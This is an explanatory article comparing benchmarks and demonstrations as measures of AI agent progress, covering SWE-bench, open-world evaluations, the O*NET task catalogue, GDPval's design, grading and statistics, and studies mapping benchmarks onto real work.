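# Benchmarks and demonstrations as measures of progress in AI agents

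## Two ways to measure what AI agents can do

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps to complete a task. Benchmarks and demonstrations are two common ways to find out what agents can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run the same way on every agent. A demonstration is one task, or a few, that an agent carries out and someone shows as evidence of what agents can do. Companies use both when they release a model. For instance, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has a section on measured performance and a list of feats, including designing three working electronic devices from scratch.

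Writing software is a good case for comparing the two methods because people have used both to measure it. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, uses real problem reports from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss their code. The agent gets a snapshot of a program's code and has to resolve the reported problem, and a set of tests is used to check whether it has (Hua, Na and colleagues, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, 2026). The result is a percentage. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a similar benchmark with ten tasks from companies' private code, such as getting billing right or migrating customers. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 38.8%.

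The other approach is to ask agents to write one large program and then examine the result. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) reports that 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude, at a cost of about $20,000, wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine) capable of building the Linux kernel. There is no leaderboard for such a project, so people who know about compilers have to judge how good it is.

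In both cases, the model runs inside software called a scaffold, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. Carlini's scaffold is mostly a loop that starts a new session whenever the last one ends, with a rule that stops two copies from taking the same job. A result therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and Specific Labs lists both for each entry. Systems can also be agents to different degrees. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) consider a system more agentic when its environment and goals are more complex, when it needs less supervision, or when it plans and uses tools more.

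An agent's log is the record of everything it did, read and wrote during a task. The deliverable is what the agent must produce, such as a document, a file or a changed database. Testers can score a deliverable with automatic tests or against a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. They can also ask experts to compare it with a human expert's version. The win-or-tie rate is the share of these comparisons in which the experts judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

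### Average performance and best performance

A benchmark estimates average performance over a set of tasks, while a demonstration shows that an agent can do something at least once. Much of the disagreement about what AI can do comes from confusing the two.

Suppose that on task *i* an agent has a probability p_i of succeeding in any one attempt. A benchmark with n tasks estimates the mean:

(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n

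Strictly, a demonstration shows only that an agent's success rate on one task, p, is above zero under the conditions the demonstrator arranged. If the agent succeeded on its only attempt, a true success rate below 5% starts to look unlikely, but any rate from 5% to 100% remains plausible. The evidence is weaker still if the agent made many attempts and the demonstrator showed only the best one. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

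Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) concede in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a one-off success may show a task is feasible but give little evidence about a typical attempt. They ask evaluators to report success rates per dollar or over many attempts where they can afford to. They still want best-case results as an early warning, because a task that an agent can do today with a large budget and some help may soon be routine and cheap, and institutions need time to prepare.

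Benchmarks are poorly suited to giving that warning, partly because elicitation, the effort that goes into getting an agent's best possible performance, is expensive. Running one agent on a hundred tasks that each cost as much as Carlini's compiler would cost $2 million. Elicitation also requires human help, because an agent may stall on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) or a crashed server, which have little to do with the ability being measured. In one long run, a person can clear such obstacles by hand, which is called an intervention, but nobody can do this across hundreds of tasks every time a new model appears.

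Average scores are also incomplete, because they don't measure reliability, which is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same or a similar task. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half the time. Someone deciding whether to hand over a particular job would treat these two agents very differently.

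An average is also less reliable when it covers few tasks. Real-SWE ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on ten tasks, for a total of 640 runs. If the runs were evenly spread, each combination attempted each task eight times, and Fable 5.1's 38.8% represents 31 successes in 80 runs. If those runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. But they are repeated attempts at only ten tasks, so 38.8% is a less precise estimate of performance on new tasks than it appears.

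Benchmarks let evaluators compare agents. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee merges several software benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Demonstrations can't support such a fine distinction, because evaluators run them only once or a few times, and results can vary more between runs than between agents.

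### Why the field tests in common

Shared tests also became common because they let researchers compare methods. Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that machine learning moved fast because its researchers adopted three practices together: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing in open challenges. Each challenge has a public dataset, a numerical measure of success and a public leaderboard. A researcher who hears of a new idea can run it within minutes and immediately see whether it beats the old one.

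Donoho thinks that if deep learning had not broken through in 2012, the same practices would have driven striking progress with some other technique, as they did in earlier decades with face, fingerprint and voice recognition. He offers this as his own opinion, and it is hard to test. Shared tests let groups that have never met build on each other's results, and this weaker claim is enough to explain why researchers keep using them.

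Demonstrations give up most of the benefits of standardisation. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because they think standardisation is part of the problem with benchmarks. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, so agents can become very good at the test without improving as much in the underlying ability. Several prominent benchmarks are saturated, meaning the best agents score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them, and some of their replacements are already close to saturation.

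### From quizzes to open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues place benchmarks and demonstrations on a gradient with five levels, rather than in the two separate categories used so far. Evaluators move along this gradient as agents become too capable for the simpler tests. An essay version of the paper gives examples for each level.

| Level | Examples | What evaluators look at | Main weakness |
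|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions | One answer, often multiple choice | People rarely use a model this way |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | A written reply | Exchanges are short |
| Agent benchmark, outcome only | SWE-bench; WebArena, which tests work on websites | Whether the agent finished the task | Says nothing about how |
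| Agent benchmark with log analysis | Transcript analysis by the UK AI Security Institute; the time-horizon measure of METR, a nonprofit evaluator | The outcome and the log | Tasks are still predefined and run in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment |
| Open-world evaluation | Carlini's compiler; a small office shop that Claude ran | The agent's conduct over one long task | Hard to reproduce or compare |

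An open-world evaluation is a documented demonstration: a long, realistic task that people judge by reading closely what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues propose five criteria for recognising one:

- **Openness:** the agent works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
- **Length and complexity:** the task would take a person days or weeks.
- **Number of tasks:** there is one, or a small set that evaluators can inspect closely.
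- **Intervention:** people may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- **Method:** the verdict rests mainly on detailed study of the logs, and much less on an average score.

No single criterion separates the two kinds of evaluation, and some cases are hard to classify. The compiler project ran in a sandbox without internet access, yet Kapoor and colleagues count it as an open-world evaluation because it otherwise fits the pattern. Carlini calls it a "capability benchmark" and has given the same task to successive Claude models. GDPval, a set of work tasks from many occupations, closely resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the results by hand, but resembles an outcome-only benchmark in its common automated version, where a language model does the grading. The label therefore depends on both the task and how people run and score it.

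Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser so the flaws could be fixed. Kapoor and colleagues would count such work as an evaluation only if someone systematically and publicly recorded what the agent did and what people did.

They present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks and say they do not consider these evaluations more informative across the board. Long, messy trials can reveal tasks that agents still fail, which can then be used to build new benchmarks. Even a saturated benchmark can still measure cost and reliability. This seems right, but it leaves open which method should carry more weight for tracking progress over several years. That depends a good deal on whether a benchmark's tasks are representative of a wider set of tasks.

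### A catalogue of work

An average benchmark score depends on which tasks it covers, so relating it to human work requires a list of the tasks that work involves, called a task taxonomy. The most relevant one here is O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its current release, 31.0, contains 18,838 task statements, together with ratings of how important, relevant and frequent tasks are within an occupation. It also links tasks to about 2,000 "detailed work activities", which are worded generally enough to recur across jobs. This shared wording addresses an old complaint. According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), critics of the department's earlier occupational dictionary objected that it had no common language for describing different jobs.

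The occupations come from the Standard Occupational Classification, which federal agencies use to sort all workers into 867 detailed occupations. These are grouped into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. Each occupation has a six-digit code. The first two digits give the major group, the third gives the minor group, the fourth and fifth give the broad occupation, and the last gives the detailed occupation. For example, biochemists and biophysicists (19-1021) belong to the broad occupation of biological scientists (19-1020). O*NET divides some of the occupations further, for a total of 1,016 titles, and collects detailed data on 923 of them.

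O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 17 tasks for software developers (code 15-1252.00). One of them covers correcting errors in existing software, which is roughly what SWE-bench tests, as well as adapting software to new hardware and improving its performance. Building a compiler falls under designing and developing software systems, and also involves some testing. Other tasks include working out what users need and whether it is feasible within time and cost limits, consulting customers, writing status reports, supervising programmers and training people to use new equipment.

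The 17 tasks differ in time and importance, so a bug-fixing benchmark does not necessarily capture a seventeenth of the job. Coverage, the share of a taxonomy's categories that contain at least one benchmark task, is separate from representativeness, which is how closely the mix, scope and conditions of the test tasks match those of the work they stand for. A benchmark with one toy problem for each of the 17 tasks could have full coverage and still represent the job very poorly.

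Handel (2016), in _The O*NET content model_, finds the catalogue's scope and samples of workers impressive, but also finds gaps, duplication and survey questions that are often vague or overly complex. A benchmark that samples from the catalogue inherits some of these flaws.

### What a score means

Hua and colleagues draw on Samuel Messick, a theorist of educational testing, who held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than being a fixed property of the test. He defined it as the degree to which evidence and reasoning support what someone concludes from the score. The same SWE-bench percentage can therefore support one conclusion and fail to support another. If the tests are sound, it is fairly safe to conclude that an agent resolves about that share of similar problems when given the code and the tests. Concluding that the agent can do about that share of a developer's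 job needs far more evidence, because SWE-bench stops before code review and deployment and leaves out most of the 17 tasks. Michael Kane, a later validity theorist, describes the path from performance to conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support.

Arguments about agents often involve two kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability people claim it measures, and predictive validity if its scores forecast results outside the test. A test can have one without the other. A vocabulary quiz might forecast law school grades quite well without testing any legal reasoning. A benchmark might measure bug-fixing accurately but still be a poor guide to how much faster a company ships software, if the company's delays are in code review.

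A researcher can judge construct validity by examining the tasks, the grading and the logs. Judging predictive validity requires collecting results from real use and checking whether agents with higher scores did better there. This is at least possible for a benchmark with many entrants. A single demonstration by one agent doesn't provide a set of scores to compare with those results, so any forecast from it has to rest on an argument that the task resembles the work people care about.

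## GDPval, a benchmark sampled from a catalogue of occupations

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to measure how well AI models do paid professional work. Its designers used GDP statistics, wage data and O*NET to choose 44 occupations, then hired people from those occupations to write tasks based on their own jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues explain in *GDPval* (2025) that they wanted an earlier signal than figures on adoption and growth can provide. Those figures come late because technologies like electricity took decades to spread through the economy, but researchers can test a model's abilities as soon as it exists.

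### Choosing the occupations

The designers began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together, these sectors make up about 76% of GDP. The designers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, so some classifications are odd. Private detectives and general and operations managers, for example, both count as retail.

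For each sector, GDPval includes the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages (roughly, the number of workers times their average pay). Retail has only four, so the total is 44.

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Occupation with the highest total wages | Share of the 44 occupations' wages | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | Property managers | 2% | 25 |
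| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers | 4% | 25 |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Supervisors of production workers | 7% | 25 |
| Professional and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers | 25% | 25 |
| Health care | 7.6% | Registered nurses | 20% | 25 |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial managers | 14% | 25 |
| Retail | 6.3% | General and operations managers | 19% | 20 |
| Wholesale | 5.8% | Sales representatives | 9% | 25 |
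| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors | 1% | 25 |

To decide which occupations were digital, the designers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every O*NET task as digital or not. They then weighted the tasks, so that an occasional chore would count for less than the core of a job. O*NET rates each task's frequency (up to 7), importance (up to 5) and relevance (up to 100). Dividing each rating by its maximum and averaging the three gives a score for the task:

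s = (frequency/7 + importance/5 + relevance/100) / 3

A task with a frequency of 3.5, an importance of 4 and a relevance of 90 would score (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.73. An occupation's digital share is the total score of its digital tasks divided by the total score of all its tasks, and occupations with a share of at least 60% qualified. O*NET had no task ratings for some occupations, including software developers, so the designers used a cruder weight based on how many times each task appears in the occupation's listings.

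To check the labels, Patwardhan and colleagues compared the digital shares with an older economic classification of work. As expected, occupations with higher shares involved more analysis and other non-routine thinking and less manual work. This supports the labels in general, but it doesn't show that 60% is the right cutoff. Some of the occupations that pass are surprising, including registered nurses, concierges and recreation workers. GDPval contains only work that can be done on a computer, so its nursing tasks cover paperwork and leave out physical care.

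### Writing and reviewing the tasks

Applicants needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and those it accepted had an average of 14 years of experience.

Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that a professional produced in response. The experts matched their requests to O*NET's task statements for their occupation so the designers could see which parts of the job the set covered. OpenAI's models then screened each submission for problems such as missing files or work that appeared to take only five minutes, though the experts could overrule the models.

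Every task also went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation then judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer on revisions. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation. Half of the public tasks would take a professional five hours or more, and the longest would take 100 hours.

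Experts rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI recruited most of the reviewers from the people who wrote the tasks. The reviewers also rated tasks one at a time, and a set of typical tasks can still leave out much of a job. The public tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities that O*NET lists for these occupations, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks it lists (14%).

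### One task from request to verdict

*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reproduces one of the public tasks in full. The task, which comes from the work of audio and video technicians, is to produce a stage plot, a diagram that a touring band sends ahead to each venue so that the crew can set up the equipment.

The request describes what each of the band's five members needs. The two main singers use in-ear monitors but also want loudspeakers, called wedges, in front of them. The drummer also sings, doesn't use in-ear monitors, and wants a wedge at about the 10 o'clock position carrying both main singers' voices. The bass player has a microphone for talking to the audience and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs a DI box (which connects an instrument to the sound system). The deliverable is a one-page landscape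 PDF with icons for all the equipment, labels for each person's microphone and wedge, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

A grader can check much of this by counting, since a correct plot has four microphones, two DI boxes and five wedges. Other parts call for judgement, such as whether a crew in a hurry could read the diagram. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted graders to consider style and presentation as well as correctness, so they used comparisons between whole deliverables as their main measure.

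For such a comparison, an expert from the same occupation receives the request, any reference files, and two or more unlabeled deliverables, including one by a human professional. The expert ranks them and explains the ranking in writing. At launch, OpenAI ran each model three times on each request and had three people grade each result, which gives nine verdicts per task. If the graders preferred the model's stage plot in three verdicts, called a tie in two, and preferred the technician's in four, the model's win-or-tie rate on this task would be 5/9, or 56%. Its overall score is the average across all 220 tasks.

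The graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### The 2025 results

OpenAI tested seven models at launch. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. All seven models are now several generations old, so this figure is far out of date as an estimate of what AI can do.

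According to the written explanations, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file and didn't deliver it, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly on formatting. Claude's strength was the look of its documents and slides, while GPT-5's was accuracy, so two models could get similar scores for different reasons. Models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

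A win-or-tie rate doesn't show how bad the losses were, so OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing deliverables. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning someone could have used the work although the human's was better. About 29% were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In the remaining 23%, the new graders thought GPT-5's version was better than the human's.

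Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save. On average, the public tasks took a person 404 minutes, by the experts' own estimates. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, but someone has to check its work, which took 109 minutes on average, and redo it if it isn't good enough. If H is the time a person needs, M the model's time, R the review time and w the model's win rate, the expected time is:

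T = M + R + (1 − w)H

With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this comes to about 4 + 109 + 246, or 360 minutes, which reduces the 90-fold gain to a factor of 1.12. For GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, the same calculation gives a longer time than doing the work unaided. The estimate understates the benefit by assuming that a person starts again from scratch whenever the model's version loses, even if that version was usable. It also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the benefit.

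### How far the graders agreed

Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. The agreement rate gives full credit when two verdicts match, half credit when only one is a tie, and none when they are opposite.

The five-point gap is more significant than it looks, because graders would often agree by luck. If a model wins half of its comparisons and there are no ties, two graders who toss coins will agree 50% of the time. The human graders did 21 points better than that, and the automated grader did 16 points better. Chance agreement is higher for weak models. If a model wins only one comparison in eight, two graders who guess at that rate will agree about 78% of the time. This may partly explain why Patwardhan and colleagues found the most agreement on the least capable models,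 though they point out that these models' work is also easier to tell apart from a professional's.

The automated grader agreed less with the experts about the stronger OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own writing. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Three of these are software development tasks that need languages other than Python, which leaves only two public tasks it can reliably grade for software developers, the occupation with the third-highest total wages in the set.

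OpenAI still recommends human graders, but they are expensive. Testing a model involves nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading one model would therefore take one person about a year of full-time work.

### Better prompts and missing context

GDPval scores depend on how the model is prompted. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. OpenAI wrote a general prompt that told the model to convert its files to images, look at them and fix any problems. With this prompt, the model inspected its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

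A five-point gain from telling a model to check its work suggests that part of the original gap between GPT-5 and the professionals had little to do with professional knowledge. It also means a developer can raise a score without changing the model.

In one experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The full request for the stage plot lists every musician's equipment and preferences, which a real technician might have to learn by talking to the band.

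One of GDPval's main limits, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, is that each task is precisely specified and the model cannot ask questions or respond to feedback. The benchmark also leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. They describe the set as a limited first cut of knowledge work, with only 44 occupations and 30 tasks in each.

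### A purposive sample

GDPval is a purposive sample, meaning that people chose its contents to serve a purpose. OpenAI picked the sectors and occupations by rule, recruited experts who had impressive careers and were willing to take part, and let them base tasks on their own work. It is not a random sample, in which every task that accountants do in a year, for example, would have a known chance of selection.

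A win-or-tie rate of 50% on GDPval doesn't imply that a model matches professionals on half of the work in these occupations, let alone half of the work in the economy. The experts who chose the tasks may have favoured ones that are easy to package as a request with a few files, or ones that show off their skill, and nobody can correct for this without knowing how they chose.

Every occupation has five public tasks, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. Real estate accounts for 11% of the public tasks but only 2% of the wages, partly because GDP includes rent as well as pay. Users could reweight the results by wages, but the score would then depend heavily on a few occupations with five tasks each.

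Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing domains by GDP share or O*NET is a mistake if the goal is to track the best models, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields.

Even without these problems, a score from a limited number of tasks would be uncertain. Suppose that the tasks are independent draws from some larger pool of similar tasks, and that each one is simply a success or a failure. For a score p on n tasks, the 95% margin of error is about:

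1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a score of 50%, this gives:

| Set of tasks | Number of tasks | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks for one occupation | 5 | ±44 |
| Public tasks for most sectors | 25 | ±20 |
| All tasks for one occupation | 30 | ±18 |
| All public tasks | 220 | ±7 |
| Full set | 1,320 | ±3 |

The overall public score is therefore moderately precise, but a score for one occupation is almost useless. A model that scores 50% on the five nursing tasks might have a true rate anywhere from 6% to 94% on similar tasks, so it is easy to read too much into charts of scores by occupation.

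These margins are somewhat too wide for the launch results, because averaging nine verdicts per task removes some of the noise. If the true win-or-tie rates on different tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the nine verdicts were independent, the margin would fall to about 4 points for 220 tasks and 28 points for five. But tasks by the same expert may resemble each other, which would widen the margins. Comparisons between two models are more precise than either model's score, since both face the same tasks and a hard task tends to lower both scores. More tasks of the same kind would shrink all these errors but would not reduce bias in how the experts chose them.

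### GDPval-AA and model judges

Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, which uses the 220 public tasks but replaces the expert graders with language models. All the models being tested run in the same scaffold, with tools for searching the web, reading pages, running code and viewing images, and have up to 250 turns to finish a task. The shared scaffold makes the models easier to compare than they were at OpenAI's launch of GDPval, when Claude ran through its ordinary user interface and OpenAI's models had a different set of tools.

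For each comparison, the software hides the models' names and gives two models' submissions for the same task to one judge from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. For the stage plot, the judge would receive the request and two PDFs, both as text and as images, and decide which was the better response, without using the technician's own plot.

Artificial Analysis turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of d points should win this share of its comparisons:

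1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The fitting method also allows for judges who sometimes prefer the worse submission. Elo ratings are only relative, so Artificial Analysis has to fix one of them, and it sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The previous version anchored the scale to human professional work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. A rating now shows how a model compares with other models, but no longer shows whether its work is as good as a professional's.

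In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. A model with a 10-point lead would be expected to win about 51% of comparisons, and Opus 5.5, which is 266 points above the fixed model, would be expected to beat it in about 82%. Settings can matter more than the choice between leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1830 at its maximum effort setting and 1753 at the one below.

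These ratings come entirely from model judges and the 47.6% from 2025 entirely from human experts, so one can't be converted into the other. Claude Opus 5.5 may well produce better deliverables than the professionals on most of these tasks, but its rating can't show whether it does.

Model judges might also miss some of the same mistakes as the models they grade. Nine of the fifteen highest entries are Claude models, as is one of the three judges, Claude Opus 5. This alone isn't evidence of bias, since the other two judges come from competitors and Claude also did well with human graders in 2025. On a separate legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis checked whether a similar panel favoured the judges' own model families and found very little favouritism. However, Claude Opus 5 ranks only fifteenth on these tasks, so it may be unable to spot some mistakes that the leading models make.

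Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its overall index of model intelligence in version 5.0, though it still publishes the ratings separately. The index now gives the largest share of its weight for knowledge work to AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's own set of 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of source files. OpenAI still uses GDPval in its economic research, and its *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares gains on the benchmark with growth in business use.

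## How much of real work benchmarks cover, and whether they should

OpenAI designed GDPval to span many kinds of work, yet its public tasks involve only 14% of the specific tasks that O*NET lists for its 44 occupations. Most agent benchmarks were not designed to be that broad. Several groups have mapped existing benchmarks onto O*NET, and their estimates of coverage range from about 5% to over half, mostly because they count different things. Some analysts argue that benchmarks shouldn't aim to cover the whole economy.

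### Mapping 43 benchmarks onto O*NET

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and used a language model to match the tasks to O*NET. They included benchmarks in which agents act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some tasks correspond to real work. The collection includes SWE-bench, GDPval, tests of online shopping and travel planning, two tests of social skills, and two of physical work.

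They classified each task by domain and by skill. The domains are O*NET's 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which branch into occupations and then tasks. The skills are O*NET's 41 work activities, such as "getting information", which O*NET groups into information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the taxonomy and each task's instructions, and had it list every domain and skill relevant to the task. To save money, they took tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks.

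They calculated coverage as:

c(E, T) = |φ(E)| / |P(T)|

Here E is a set of benchmark tasks, T is a taxonomy, φ(E) is the set of categories the model assigned to those tasks, and P(T) is the set of all categories in T. By this measure, the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills.

The domain figures must be shares of job families, because they are all multiples of 1/23. SWE-bench's 13.0% is 3 of the 23 families, GDPval's 47.8% is 11, and the total of 56.5% is 13, which doesn't mean that benchmarks cover over half of all occupations. Similarly, 85.4% is 35 of the 41 work activities.

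The 56.5% figure is generous, because a job family counts as covered if the benchmarks include a single task from it. Even by this standard, the benchmarks miss ten job families.

A few of the skill figures seem to use a different unit. TravelPlanner's 44.4% equals 4 of the 9 groups into which O*NET sorts the 41 activities, and no whole number of activities out of 41 gives that percentage. As a result, TravelPlanner, which only tests trip planning, looks about as broad as OSWorld, which tests general computer use and covers 46.3%.

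Wang and colleagues describe two versions of their human check. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of domains and 93% of skills. The annotators were judging the model's answers, which probably produces more agreement than classifying the tasks from scratch.

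Most of the disagreements came from vague tasks. For instance, "build a music recommendation system" could belong to media or to computing. These cases were most common in ColBench and GAIA, two of the four benchmarks with the highest domain coverage, so some of their apparent breadth may come from uncertain labels. However, the model's labels for GDPval's public tasks cover 24 of the 41 work activities, close to the 26 that OpenAI counted for the same tasks.

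### Mostly programming

Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks overwhelmingly involve computing and mathematics, and that most of these are programming tasks. This job family accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management, legal work, and architecture and engineering get very little attention, although people in these fields do most of their work on computers:

| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
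|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The researchers blame benchmarks' limited coverage of real work on convenience. Benchmark designers prefer tasks they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically. A programmer's tests can show within seconds whether a bug is gone, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a manager hired the right person.

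Wang and colleagues see a similar pattern in skills, with benchmarks concentrating on getting information and working with computers and largely ignoring interacting with others, which is part of nearly every job. They stress that the two favoured skills make up only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, but neither share is below average, since an even spread over 41 skills would give each 2.4%. They calculated the shares by weighting each occupation's workers by how important the skill is to the job. The neglect of interpersonal work is the stronger part of this finding.

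The counts are also an imperfect measure of where AI developers put their effort. A task in an obscure benchmark counts the same as one in a benchmark that every company reports. And because most large benchmarks contributed about 300 tasks, the totals depend partly on how many benchmarks researchers published in each field.

The focus on programming isn't obviously a mistake, either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents can use software for many other kinds of work, so progress in programming may speed up progress elsewhere. An agent that can write a script to reconcile two ledgers has a skill that accountants need. But a programming score alone can't show whether the agent would notice that one of the ledgers uses the wrong exchange rate.

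### Relevant tasks can still be unrepresentative

Matching a task to a job family shows that the task is relevant to that kind of work, but not that it is representative of it. Wang and colleagues make this distinction and point out that many benchmarks use simplified tasks that leave out important details.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. It takes 615 questions from 238 business school cases and maps them to O*NET, where they cover 24 of the 41 work activities. In one question, the model has to advise a hospital's chief medical officer on whether to promote an excellent clinician who clashes with the hospital's collaborative culture.

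This helps to fill the gap in management, and models did well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a leading model, met 88.4% of the rubric criteria based on instructors' solutions, and met every criterion on 49.6% of the questions. But the case supplies the relevant facts in writing, whereas a real medical officer would have to find out what colleagues think of the clinician and then deal with the consequences of the decision. The question is relevant to management, but it covers only the analytical part of the job.

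Wang and colleagues used the number of skills a task involves as a rough measure of its complexity. About 27% of the tasks need only one skill, and 33% need at least four. Tasks that people wrote for GDPval and for TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, tend to combine more skills than automatically generated ones. The number of skills is useful evidence of complexity, but it doesn't directly measure realism, since a contrived task can involve many skills.

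They also tried to measure how complex a task agents can complete without help. A language model divided the logs of past runs into steps and counted the smallest steps in each piece of work. Navigating to a menu on a dictionary website has a complexity of 1, for example, while implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm has a complexity of 14. If SR(k) is an agent's success rate at complexity k, and H is the success rate that a user requires, then:

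Autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Most job families had few or no benchmark tasks above a complexity of 6. In software engineering, which had many, success fell sharply as complexity rose. The runs used older models, so the success rates are out of date, but the shortage of complex tasks outside a few fields is a finding about the benchmarks.

The formula can also give a misleading result if success doesn't fall steadily as complexity rises. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at complexity 1, 60% at complexity 2 and 85% at complexity 3. For a user who requires 80%, its autonomy level would be 3, even though it fails 40% of the time at complexity 2. This could happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information and coordinate with others particularly on simpler tasks.

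### One set of benchmarks, four coverage figures

A newer map from Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, shows that coverage depends heavily on whether one counts tasks or occupations. For *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and used a language model to match their prompts to O*NET tasks, following the method of Wang and colleagues. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered.

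| Unit | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Job families with at least one covered occupation | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| Occupations | 208 of 923 | 23% |
| O*NET tasks | 924 of 18,797 | 5% |
| Working hours | – | about 10% |

All four figures describe the same benchmarks, but one could conclude from the first that researchers test most kinds of work, and from the third that they test almost none. The average covered occupation has only about four covered tasks, while occupations in O*NET average about 20, so calling an occupation "covered" overstates how much of it benchmarks test.

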